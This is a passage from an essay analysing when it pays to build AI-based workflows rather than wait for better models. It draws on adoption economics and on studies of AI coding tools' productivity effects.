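If a new model comes out every four months, even the fragile workflow saves slightly more time than it takes to build. At one every two months, the durable workflow is still well worth building, though the fragile one is not. But the large totals take years to accumulate. At the slower rate of change, the durable workflow saves about 104 hours in its first year and the fragile one 45, so the difference between them matters less for a project that will end soon.

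The faster rate is realistic for somebody who adopts every major release. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists three releases of Anthropic models during its study period, in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. Two changes in five months make *m* = 0.4, and at that rate the fragile workflow saves 31 hours, which is less than the time spent on it.

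A workflow's owner could skip every second release. If upgrading across two releases at once does as much damage as two separate upgrades, the fragile workflow then saves 52 hours instead of 31, and the durable one saves 263 instead of 250. But the owner would use an older model for several months, and that loss may exceed what the workflow saves.

It's better to apply the formula to each part of a workflow than to the whole. Suppose half of the 40 hours goes into a test set with *f* = 0.9 and half into elaborate prompt wording with *f* = 0.2, and each part saves 5 hours a month. At *m* = 0.5, the test set saves 100 hours, but the wording saves only 12.5, which is less than the 20 hours spent on it. The whole workflow saves more time than it takes to build, but its owner would do better to build the test set and leave the prompt simple.

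The same calculation applies to repairing a workflow after a change of model. If the fragile workflow loses 8 of its 10 hours a month, restoring them is worth 8/(0.5 × 0.8) = 20 hours at the faster rate of change, so the repair is worthwhile if it takes less than half as long as the original build.

### What a jump does to the calculation

A capability jump can be treated as a single model change that causes an unusually large loss of benefit. Suppose the durable workflow would normally keep 90% of its benefit at each change, but keeps only 20% at the next one. With *m* = 0.25, the expected total falls from 400 hours to 40 + 0.2 × 400 = 120, which is still three times the hours spent building it. If an acceleration permanently doubled *m* instead, the total would be 200 hours, or less if each change also destroyed more of the benefit.

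Waiting for a jump saves at most the 40 hours of building, and only if the new model makes the whole workflow unnecessary. Each month of waiting gives up 10 hours of savings. So if the jump is more than four months away, building now is better even in the worst case, as long as no earlier change of model damages the workflow. In general, waiting can make sense only for up to *K*/*b*, the time the workflow needs to save as many hours as it took to build. A forecast that a jump is likely sometime in the late 2020s is no reason to postpone a project that saves those hours within a few months, though it could be a good reason to hesitate over one that needs three years to do so.

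If the workflow can't yet do its job, *b* is close to zero and a company gives up almost nothing by waiting. For example, a company whose trial agent fails at most of its tasks can put off the expensive parts of the project until a better model appears, and collect test cases in the meantime.

### Expected improvements can delay adoption

Economists studied this choice long before current AI models. Nathan Rosenberg argued in a 1976 article that expectations about future innovation strongly influence whether firms adopt what is already available. According to the summary of the 1983 reprint, *On technological expectations*, behaviour that seems irrational if nothing will change often makes sense when change is expected. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, built a model of firms that expect better versions of a technology, tested it, and found empirical support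 for Rosenberg's argument.

An announcement of faster progress can therefore slow the adoption of current products. With steady progress, a better model is always a few months off, so a firm that waits only because a better one is coming will have the same reason to wait when it arrives. An expected jump gives the firm a point at which to stop waiting, but only if the date is reasonably certain. In AI, Rosenberg's argument applies more to the money and time a firm puts into building around a model than to the model subscription, which it can cancel.

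### Skills that transfer only partly

Skill with an old technology can also discourage people from switching. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a person who gets better at a technology by using it, up to a limit that only a better technology can raise. Each switch destroys some of that skill, and a bigger technological leap destroys more. A very skilled person may therefore never switch again, while a less skilled person keeps switching and eventually overtakes them.

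For example, suppose a perfect user could produce 100 units with the old technology and 130 with the new one. An expert who makes 90 units with the old technology might start at 65% of the new limit, or 84.5 units, and so produce less at first by switching. A beginner who makes 60 units with the old technology might start at 55% of the new limit, or 71.5 units, and so produce more immediately. If the beginner later reaches 90% of the new limit, they will make 117 units, well above the 90 units of an expert who never switched.

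The expert errs by looking only at the first period. Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, extended the model to firms that also value future profits. They proved that overtaking can still happen if firms care little about the future, but not if they are patient enough. A patient firm accepts an initial loss because it expects to learn the new technology. Karp and Lee mention industries in post-war Europe and Japan that rebuilt with the latest technology and eventually overtook established competitors elsewhere.

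With steady progress, users lose a little skill at each switch, and a patient user keeps up. A jump makes users lose more skill at once, and the most experienced lose the most, although the higher limit gives them more reason to relearn. For AI models this loss may be small, since people learned quickly in the image experiment by Jahani's team. Developers also retire old models, so experts usually can't keep using them for long. The greater danger is probably that experienced users switch models but keep habits that suited the old one.

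### Costs that come before gains

New technology often brings costs before measurable gains, so returns measured soon after an investment understate its value. He and colleagues compare AI adoption with the "productivity paradox" of information technology between the 1970s and 1990s, when large investments in computers paid off only after firms had reorganised their work and staff had learned new skills.

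Steady progress favours starting early, because much of the reorganisation should remain useful through several models. Starting early can also help before a jump. Suppose a company needs nine months to reorganise and a much better model arrives in six. If the company starts now, it will be ready three months after the model arrives, rather than nine months after if it waits. The advantage disappears if the new model requires a different organisation, for instance if the company has trained a large team to correct errors that the model no longer makes.

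### Returns at one software company

He and colleagues had unusually good data on such a delay. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within twelve months by using AI. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to a program. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

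Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Company-wide changes could explain some of that rise, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and then kept growing. Their main estimate is that output increased by a factor of 1.46 at the level of AI use in April 2026. In a month-by-month analysis, the factor was 1.51 after three months, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine.

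The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods, which compare each user only with people who hadn't yet started, gave average gains of just 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods underestimate a gain that grows with use.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of only about 1.7. Each additional pull request cost roughly $45 in tool fees, which is cheap if it saves even an hour of an engineer's time. That figure leaves out the cost of reviewing the extra code. Pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share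 with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The rate at which developers undid changes did not rise, but that rate would not reveal code that is merely hard to maintain.

The company was also well placed to benefit from AI, because it set no limits on AI spending and had many new code repositories (separately stored projects). Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is statistically uncertain. A firm that relies on old software has less to gain from the same investment, at least with the models in this study.

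These figures give a rough value for *D* in the waiting rule. A 2.09-fold rise in about 13.5 months is a doubling time of nearly 13 months, which puts the threshold at about 18 months. Few programming projects are that long. The true threshold is probably higher, since some of the rise came from people using AI more heavily. Somebody who had waited would also have missed any part of the rise that came from practice.

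### Practice or better models?

He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of practice from that of better models. In a statistical model that included both a developer's past AI use and the three release dates, output rose with past use. Developers may improve with practice, but productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code, so higher output could be the cause of the past use rather than its result. The researchers could not isolate the effects of the releases. They tested a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model had come out, and found as large an effect as for the real ones, because AI use was rising throughout the company at the time.

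*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) attributes most of the gain to better models rather than practice. The study followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their commits (recorded changes to code) declined and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. If practice were the main cause, the effect would probably have grown in the earlier months too. For comparison, the team studied early users of GitHub Copilot's autocomplete in 2022, whose model didn't change during the period. Their gain did not grow after an initial spike.

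This is the closest available test of what happens to early adopters when the model changes, but it includes only early adopters. Months of practice may have helped them get more out of Opus 4.5 than a newcomer would have. A direct test would compare experienced users with similar people who started on release day, which neither He's team nor Demirer's did. If the newcomers caught up within a few weeks, early practice would have little lasting value, and people who waited would have missed only the savings from the months in between.

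### From more code to more products

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each new AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier to reduce distortion from hidden AI use in the comparison group.

| Tools in use | Increase in commits |
|---|---|
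| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Autocomplete and agents that work alongside the developer | 140% |
| Both, and agents that work on their own | 180% |

With all three kinds of tool, the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. Four large app marketplaces showed a similar pattern. Most had more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces.

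Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with a single stage, if a share *s* of the cost of a release goes into work that AI makes free and unlimited, releases can grow at most by a factor of

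(1 − s)^(−1/3).

If writing code is half the cost, the gain is 26%, however good the AI becomes at writing it. A team limited by review would therefore gain little by waiting for a model that only writes code faster. It would gain more by improving its tests and review process now, and these should also keep much of their value when the model changes. This reasoning would not apply to a model that could reliably do the review itself, because that would remove the bottleneck.

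### Effects on profit

The effect on company profits is smaller still. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6% called the effect significant and credited AI with at least 5% of that profit. Meanwhile, the share of large companies using AI agents beyond the trial stage had risen from 27% to 40%.

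We would expect a flat share if costs come before gains, but also if many of these projects will never pay off. The survey can't distinguish the two, since it relies on respondents' own judgement and doesn't show how long each company had been using AI. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the most successful companies had redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing procedures. This fits the history of computers, though more profitable companies may find it easier to pay for such changes. About a fifth of respondents said running costs were already limiting their use of AI.

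Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. Changes of model affect such a program less than a workflow that relies on a model, because ordinary software keeps running after the model that wrote it is retired. A later model might write the program more cheaply, but a company that waits has to manage without it or pay for the commercial product in the meantime.
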